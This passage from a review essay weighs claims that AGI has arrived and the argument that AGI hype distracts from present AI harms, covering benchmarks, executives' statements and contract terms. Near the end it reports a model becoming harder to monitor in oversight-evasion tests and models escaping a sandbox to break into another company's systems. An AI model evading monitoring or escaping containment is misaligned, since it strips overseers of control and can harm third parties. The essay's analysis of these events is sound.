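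The evidence fits Chen and colleagues' definition less well than they suggest, because doing well on hard exams does not show that a model can do almost all cognitive tasks. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Chen and colleagues can reply that no individual does everything, but this reply works best for specialist skills that most people lack, such as proving theorems. It works less well for memory, since nearly every healthy adult can remember a conversation from the day before.

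David Duffy, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the article on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, compares this gap to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory. He thinks someone with such a deficit can still be generally intelligent. That seems right, but severe amnesia prevents a person from doing many of the cognitive tasks that other people can do. The comparison therefore supports calling LLMs intelligent but casts doubt on whether they meet the definition Chen and colleagues started from.

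### Agency, bodies and world models

Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs don't form their own goals or start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents usually act only after someone gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require initiative, because an oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this conclusion much too hasty. He thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to reach them. "Agency" can mean starting work without being asked or working out what to aim for once the work has begun. An employee who waits for instructions lacks the first kind but may still be very intelligent. Many jobs need the second kind, and the oracle example doesn't show that LLMs have it. Newer evidence suggests they have some, because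 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does very well at games whose goals nobody explains to it.

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if they had only communicated with it by radio, and that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story objects that they define AGI by comparison with human abilities, but then call it "an anthropocentric bias" to count the human abilities that involve a body. Conner adds that Hawking did have a body, and that a body may matter because it gives constant feedback from the world.

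Story has found an inconsistency, but it is easy to repair. Most definitions of AGI leave motor control out of "cognitive tasks", so under those definitions a machine doesn't need a body to qualify. Conner's point about feedback is harder to dismiss, though an agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages also gets feedback, at least within software.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection about world models by saying that having one requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. LLMs can do this for many everyday cases, such as what happens to a candle under a jar. Ali Hasan objects that this ignores Searle's Chinese room, but that thought experiment is about understanding, not the quality of the answers.

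A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* reports that the statistician Gary Smith asked LLMs to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. Another commenter thinks this is an engineering problem, since developers probably trained the part that handles images separately and joined it to the language model later. He expects them to fix it within one to three years. Mistakes like these show that an LLM can have a poor grasp of one area. It could still have a world model in Chen and colleagues' sense, but it would not match people at almost everything.

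### Pattern matching and errors

Some critics call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. That prediction can be tested. One commenter on Leiter Reports thinks there are strong theoretical reasons to believe that LLMs only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen, but adds that most human thinking, including most science, is interpolation too. Another replies that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples is of little use for systems this complex, because a new input can differ from the training examples in so many ways that virtually everything a network does with it counts as going beyond them.

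New mathematics is a better test than this argument over terms. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished independent technical checks, and the proof passed all the main ones, according to Inc. Russia. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised it. In VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Carl Franzen writes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. Even so, a system that failed on everything new could hardly have contributed much to such a proof. Marcus's claim that LLMs are merely less reliable on unfamiliar problems is compatible with this result.

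Chen and colleagues are less convincing on errors. They say hallucinations don't rule out general intelligence, because people also have false memories and biases. A commenter on Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can roughly describe the limits of her knowledge, and that her warnings would probably match her mistakes. He thinks an LLM's mistakes are much harder to predict. If he is right, an employer has to check all the model's work but only some of the professor's, which makes the model worth less even when both make the same number of errors.

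They also address how much data LLMs need, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a good reply if one defines AGI by what a system can do, but it fails under Chollet's definition, which makes the faster learner more intelligent. Elisa Freschi makes the related objection that children learn language from far less data than an LLM, so they are probably doing something different.

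### Whether people and LLMs are equally mysterious

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and LLMs as two black boxes that observers can judge only by their output. He argues that the concept of intelligence comes from people, and that there is no rival explanation of what they do. But people built LLMs and know that these systems work by statistically predicting text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains an LLM's behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that the LLM is intelligent. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

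Knowing how developers train a model is different from knowing how the finished model reaches an answer. A model that solves a problem and one that fails both predict text, so text prediction can't explain the difference between them. Bergen says that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci grants that an LLM's internal complexity makes it hard to retrace how it produces its output, but he thinks this doesn't make it mysterious.

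Vannacci's standard of proof is also too strict. Everything a machine does results from its mechanism, so no machine could behave in a way that a full account of its mechanism wouldn't explain. He says AGI is possible in principle, but his test would make it impossible to recognise. The test would also imply that people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain, which would be strange.

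The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point on Daily Nous. He agrees that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but says they should use everything they know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but she should check more carefully if she learns that a large company makes things that look like fruit. This is a good reason to treat exam results as weaker evidence about an LLM than about a person, since a person who passes a medical exam can usually do many related things as well. Chen and colleagues could accept that more varied evidence is therefore needed for machines.

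Maudlin goes further and says that output alone could never show that a machine is intelligent. His example is an enormous look-up table with a stored reply to every possible input. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ strings of 50 words and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers its size irrelevant, because the example shows that good output and intelligence are different things. He is right about that, but the example, like the Chinese room, doesn't count against AGI if AGI is defined by capability.

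*Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues slip from asking about general intelligence to using the term AGI. This matters because many readers take AGI to mean more than general intelligence. Someone who agrees that LLMs show a general kind of intelligence may still expect an AGI to be able to hold down a job.

### Announcements by executives

Executives have offered much less argument for their claims that AGI is here. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved it. According to R&D World, his standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia. A program could meet his standard with one lucky product, so the standard doesn't test generality or most of what a worker does. Greg Brockman,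 OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring and said he was "basically 70 to 80% there".

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters that people might look back on it as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had the contractual effect it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that Brockman is using "AGI" as a marketing term. In a separate interview, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang then announced that "AGI has arrived".

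On 10 September the AGI Society, which publishes a research journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The proposed tests include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen (the Coffee Test), earning a university degree alongside human students (the Robot Student Test) and doing the jobs people are paid to do (the Employment Test).

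The comparison found no direct results for Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Even for Turing's imitation game, it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The same is true of the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain from the machine's design. That test resembles Vannacci's demand, but it is easier to pass if the designers only have to be unable to explain the result. A language model would need a robot even to attempt the Coffee Test.

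The available results are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business tasks involving several steps and programs. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Around the time of these announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it.

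Some of OpenAI's published figures changed after the launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's documentation didn't even give the number of questions in that test. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its own general index, the same score as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse than Sol on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. Of these measures, that benchmark is the closest to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

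### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The strongest evidence for Brockman's claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games before release, and that people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that wins by trying everything scores badly.

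ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls the model's memory. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. The table lists the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

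| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored almost as well at the lowest setting as at the highest when its earlier reasoning was preserved. OpenAI had already found a large effect of this kind with GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that ARC's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human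 tester scored 48%.

Astra's score on the Standard harness is better for comparing it with other models, because that harness treats every company's model alike. Sol had scored 7.8% on it, and earlier in 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions human players face, because people keep their train of thought between moves. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

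A good harness can also make it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the model. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If a near-perfect score on these games were enough for AGI, Opus 5 with that harness would qualify too. Anyone who says that Astra is AGI therefore has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model together with its software.

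ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that even a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a few dozen hours of grid games test only a small part of that ability. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

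Efficiency also depends on what someone counts. Astra needed fewer actions than people, but its best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098. Human testers received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. One commenter on Leiter Reports would compare intelligence only between systems that use the same energy and space. He likens comparisons that ignore these limits to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that people have achieved flight.

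### Facts about the systems and the meaning of the word

Demis Hassabis rejects the claim that AGI exists, but he could still agree with Chen and colleagues about what the models could do in February 2026. They accepted that the models had not yet reached the superhuman tier and said AGI doesn't require it, while Hassabis requires discoveries on Einstein's scale. The two sides disagree about what "AGI" means. It is also a matter of definition whether AGI needs a body, must learn from as little data as a child does, or must work the way a mind does, so no experiment on an LLM could answer these questions.

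Marcus rejects the claim mostly on factual grounds. In an October 2025 talk, R&D World reports, he called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" and repeated his usual complaint that they handle unfamiliar problems poorly. His examples included models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when he wanted three. Those failures may not last, but his general claim is testable. He answered Huang in September by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. A system that did those tasks reliably would refute him even if nobody agreed on a definition of AGI.

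The Riemann proof revived the argument in November. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk responded by declaring that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model or giving other evidence. Yann LeCun replied that AI still can't drive a car everywhere without human help, a skill that most 17-year-olds pick up in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes a reader's objection that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. Musk and LeCun could agree about the proof and the cars and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived, because they give different weight to mathematics and driving.

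Sam Altman made a more factual claim that month, that AI is now smarter than the best scientists in most cases. He offered no evidence for it, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind evidently doesn't think AGI has arrived, since Inc. Russia reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

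Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, took a more careful approach in November when he tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he first defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He then gives the model several very different jobs. It turned a small keyboard into a games console on the first try. It also wrote a research paper on company registration fees that he judged better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model never cut anything, and the model had not preregistered its methods as he had asked.

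Mollick concludes that the model is "almost" AGI. It still fell short in taste and judgement, and he had to point out some of its worst problems. One job he gave it was to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects. He thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students. He stopped there because he worried that the business would sell customers something of poor quality, so he didn't test whether the model could run it.

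## The argument that AGI hype diverts attention from present harms

Some critics of AGI claims care less about whether the claims are true than about what people neglect while they discuss them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Claims that AGI is here or imminent run ahead of the evidence.
2. Attention, money and political effort are limited.
3. Talk of AGI takes a share of them that would otherwise go to present harms, such as misinformation and job loss.
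4. Present harms are more certain or more urgent than anything AGI might do.

They conclude that people should pay less attention to AGI and more to the harms AI does now.

Premise 3 can be true even if premise 1 is false. If there were overwhelming evidence that AGI would arrive next year, for example, newspapers would cover little else, and misinformation would probably get less space. But few people would call that coverage a distraction, so a critic who gives up premise 1 has to rely entirely on premise 4.

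Premise 1 is also true of only some claims. Elon Musk gave no evidence when he declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, but forecasts of AGI around 2030 rest on measured trends that may or may not continue.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, but premise 3 doesn't follow from it. Suppose a parliamentary committee sits for 20 days a year and spends three of them on AI, all on present harms. Alarm about AGI then leads it to spend eight days on AI, half of them on AGI and half on present harms. Present harms now get four days instead of three, because the extra days came from subjects like farming and transport. Premise 3 is about what would have happened without the talk of AGI, so showing that AGI gets a large share of attention isn't enough to establish it.

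Premise 4 combines certainty with urgency, but a harm can have one without the other. A certain harm can be too minor to be urgent, and when someone smells smoke in a building, the possible fire is urgent even though nobody has confirmed it.

### How the argument developed

The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied three days later in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They warned against being distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They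 wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The word "none" is unfair. Bender and her colleagues acknowledge that the letter recommended watermarks to help people tell real from synthetic media, a measure they had proposed themselves. They also quote its passage on economic disruption and threats to democracy. Their more defensible complaint is that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these parts.

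Some critics of AGI hype also argue that exaggerated language about AI leads people to trust chatbots uncritically and to hold the system responsible for its output instead of the company that built it. If they are right, hype does harm even when it doesn't divert attention from other problems.

In May, after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". They pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's existing risks for years. A one-sentence statement released two weeks later said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

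Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, answered that statement in the magazine Undark. His version of the argument is the closest to the four premises. He considered the risk of extinction low and listed what AI was already doing, including making up facts, reproducing bias, displacing workers and using large amounts of energy. He said people can in theory attend to both extinction risk and present harms, but "in practice, money and attention are finite". He thought the signatories had conceded this by using the word "priority". The word is weak evidence of that, since a government can have several priorities and the signatories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with biased software.

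That June, a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" objected that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that open letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Neither objection requires premise 2; a parliament with unlimited time, for example, could still hear from too narrow a group.

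In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the argument by tracing the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies that they connect to eugenics. One of these is longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with a defined purpose. This is an argument against trying to build AGI at all, and it doesn't depend on whether talk of AGI diverts attention from other subjects.

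By 2025 critics were paying more attention to governments. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) argues that politicians facing problems with no quick solution are tempted by companies that claim they can deliver AGI, and that "when policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it". It mentions crises in public health, climate and democracy, so the neglect it describes extends well beyond harms caused by AI. Its support for premise 1 is weaker than its title suggests, because it relies on the AAAI survey, which asked about scaling and not about when AGI would arrive.

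### Promises of AGI and warnings about it

Critics often attack promises of AGI and warnings of catastrophe together. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that enthusiasts and doomsayers are alike because both assume that AI is immensely powerful and bound to arrive. Calo similarly calls doomsaying "great marketing", reasoning that a technology that could end human existence must be important and a business would not want to be without it.

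But promises and warnings about AGI often come from different people with different aims. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says AGI has arrived and did not support the call to slow down in September 2026. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted companies to stop training their most powerful models, which seems an unlikely way to promote them. However, Musk, who signed it, started a rival AI company that year. Someone can also promise AGI without predicting a catastrophe, or fear a catastrophe from a system that falls well short of AGI, such as one that helps a terrorist design a virus.

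Promises and warnings about AGI may also have different effects. A government that believes the promises may subsidise AI and leave it unregulated, while one that believes the warnings may regulate it. *Nature*'s editors and Calo doubt that the warnings lead to regulation. Calo suggests that American policymakers who think AI could destroy humanity will decide they can't regulate it too much or invest too little in it, because China would get ahead. Which reaction is more common is an empirical question, and evidence that either promises or warnings draw attention away from present harms doesn't show that the other does.

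Promises about AGI can draw attention even from the safety problems that concern people worried about catastrophe. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and it called the decline serious. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) opens with AGI and covers the monitoring problem near the end. A single news story is only an illustration.

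### How claims about AGI help raise money

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the Astra briefing with the words in Fried's headline, though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler. Days earlier, Altman had described AGI as, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

The term "AGI" is useful in marketing partly because AI companies must spend so much before they know what they will earn. OpenAI says it trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips. Barfield notes that predictions of AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy.

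A small change in what investors believe can have a large effect. Suppose they think a company will be worth $1,000 billion if it builds AGI and $50 billion if it doesn't. If they give AGI a 5% chance, the company's expected value in billions of dollars is

0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 50 = 97.5

and if they give it a 20% chance, it is

0.20 × 1,000 + 0.80 × 50 = 240.

If an executive persuades investors that the company's chance of building AGI is 20% rather than 5%, the company's value more than doubles, even though the investors still think it will probably fail. Investors can therefore put huge sums into AGI companies while having considerable doubts about AGI.

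Investment is a poor check on companies' AGI forecasts if investors got their estimates from those companies. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as one of the forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because investors have "skin in the game". But a forecaster who counts both the companies' forecasts and the investment based on them is counting much of the same evidence twice. Executives can also cite the investment as a sign that serious people agree with them.

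The money also buys computing power, which has helped to improve models, so the loop isn't entirely circular. A forecast that attracts enough investment can become more likely to come true. To limit the circularity, Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict. They also warn that the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes largely from researchers who have an incentive to emphasise the speedup.

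### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Until April 2026 OpenAI also had a contractual interest in the term. When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's board had the final say on when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover it, according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. The arrangement was meant to protect OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

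The $100 billion threshold came from an agreement OpenAI and Microsoft made in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a news report based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to that report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. This wording seems to require a judgement about future profits rather than profits already earned, so it still left much open to dispute.

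The companies announced new terms twice in the next few years. The table shows what depended on AGI in each version.

| Period | Who decided whether AGI existed | What would change if it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board, with the reported profit test from 2023 | Microsoft would have no rights to the AGI technology. |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods. It would keep its licence to models and products until 2032. |
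| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

Under the October 2025 version, which OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft's access to research methods would end in 2030 even without AGI, and Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this.

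While the clause existed, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft had the clearest financial reason of any investor to dispute the declaration. OpenAI never formally made one. Brockman made his remarks about Astra four months after the clause ended, so a wish to escape Microsoft's terms can't explain them, though an interest in marketing could. Microsoft no longer has the same reason to challenge a claim of AGI. The Decoder says it now profits mainly as a major shareholder in OpenAI, so it would probably benefit if investors believed Brockman.

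### What a motive can show

When people stand to gain from a claim, their word is weaker evidence for it, but that doesn't make the claim false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within five years, then hears an executive predict it. If the executive would be 90% likely to predict this if AGI were near and 80% likely if it weren't, the listener's estimate should rise only to about 22%. If the prediction came from an expert who would be 80% likely to make it if AGI were near and 20% likely if it weren't, the estimate should rise to 50%. The executive's interest is a good reason to largely ignore the prediction, but not to lower the estimate below 20%.

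Many of the people who warn about AI have no company to promote. More than 100 professors of AI signed the May 2023 warning about extinction, according to Brauner and Chan (2023). Calo thinks most of the signatories he criticises are genuinely worried. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge explains the gap between companies and academics differently, telling Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies. Their optimism would then be sincere, but the companies would still be a biased sample of expert opinion.

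Calo also argued that calling attention to extinction costs companies far less than repairing the harm AI is already doing, and he predicted that any action on extinction would consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Fried reports that in 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra for additional safety testing and restricted its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Delaying a flagship product is more expensive than holding a workshop, but OpenAI was responding to the risk of cyberattacks, not extinction, and a short delay may still cost less than the changes Calo wanted.

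Critics of AGI talk have interests too. Shortly before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Aidan Gomez called doomsday scenarios a distraction from immediate risks such as large-scale misinformation, according to *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses*. He ran Cohere, which sells language models and could expect to lose more from limits on training them than from rules about false content. Scholars who study bias or labour need their subjects to stay on the agenda, and attacking AI hype can sell books. Bender and her colleagues accuse many academics of being financially beholden to Silicon Valley, while Reuters notes that the Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute behind the pause letter. Because every side has interests, comparing motives is unlikely to show who is right.

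### If AGI may be near

People who expect AGI soon can make the reverse argument. If AGI could arrive within a few years and change nearly everything, focusing on today's chatbots during that time distracts governments from preparing for it.

The *Nature* editorial dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) calls the editorial a serious failure of judgement for not considering the consequences of being wrong. It argues that worrying about an imaginary extinction risk would waste some effort, whereas dismissing a real one could be fatal. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) similarly complains that the editorial dismisses the risk without engaging with it.

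Sarma and colleagues make a calmer case for preparation. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, and if they are right, governments would have to make most of their preparations in that time or be too late. But Sarma and colleagues also recognise that preparation has costs, and they advise anyone who doubts that current methods can lead to AGI to concentrate on narrow AI and avoid overpreparing.

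Where effort should go depends on how much it would reduce each harm, as well as on how large the harms are. Suppose that a present harm will certainly cause a loss of 1 unit, while AGI has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100 units, for an expected loss of 2. A team of regulators could cut the present harm by a fifth, preventing a loss of 0.2 units. If the same team could lower the chance of catastrophe only from 2% to 1.9%, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.1 units and should work on the present harm, even though the expected loss from AGI is twice as large. If it could lower the chance to 1.5%, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.5 units and should work on AGI. Price and Connelly are right that certainty isn't enough to give present harms priority, but they also need to show that work on the larger risk does some good. Nobody has reliable figures for the size of that risk or for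 how much the work would reduce it.

One reply to the extinction statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), grants that extinction would be terrible but asks whether the danger is as pressing as an ongoing pandemic or the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine. It argues that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to an executive who claims that the next model could be lethal. It is weaker against someone who thinks the danger is ten years away and that protective measures will take ten years to develop, since that person has reason to start now.

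The division between present and future harms has also become less clear since 2023. Calo saw "no obvious path" from the models of the time to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was far from a threat to humanity, and the models did not defeat every safeguard. But it was a harm of the kind that people who warn about advanced AI had described, so critics who want attention on harms that have already happened now have to include it.

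### Remedies that serve both concerns

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, AI researchers Brauner and Chan argue that people should talk about both present harms and the risk of extinction, and that work on present harms could help prevent extinction.

Some agreement already exists on what to do. Besides watermarks, Bender and her colleagues want the law to require companies to document their training data and model designs, and they want the builders of AI systems to be accountable for what their products do. An inspector checking whether a model is dangerous would need much of the same information, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test for both small and large failures. One reader replied to Calo that deciding not to develop AI would also prevent the other harms on his list. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that are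 useful in milder ones.

Not every measure addresses both present harms and the risks of AGI. A watermark wouldn't stop a model from resisting shutdown, and a limit on future training wouldn't compensate an artist whose work a company has already copied. Regulators with a small staff would still have to choose which problems to work on.

Job loss overlaps with AGI more than misinformation does, because some definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, are about outperforming people at work. Talk of AGI could therefore draw attention to unemployment. But people might still focus on mass unemployment in the 2030s and overlook a clerk who loses her job this year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security measures should track AI's capabilities, while workforce policy can respond to displacement once it appears in the labour market. Calo wrote in 2023 that AI was already displacing workers, and if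 he is right, that response is already due.

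## Whether attention is in fact diverted

Talk of AGI could divert attention from present harms among some groups but not others. Voters might keep worrying about their jobs while foundations move their grants to extinction risk, or newspapers might cover both subjects while legislators take up only one. Researchers have tested the effect on public opinion with experiments, but for news coverage, funding and law they mostly have counts and comparisons, which are much weaker evidence of cause and effect.

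### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment had four groups. One saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

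Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI, some existential and some immediate. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause each outcome or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question could mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

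The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms, shown in the table, should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Month | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
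| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
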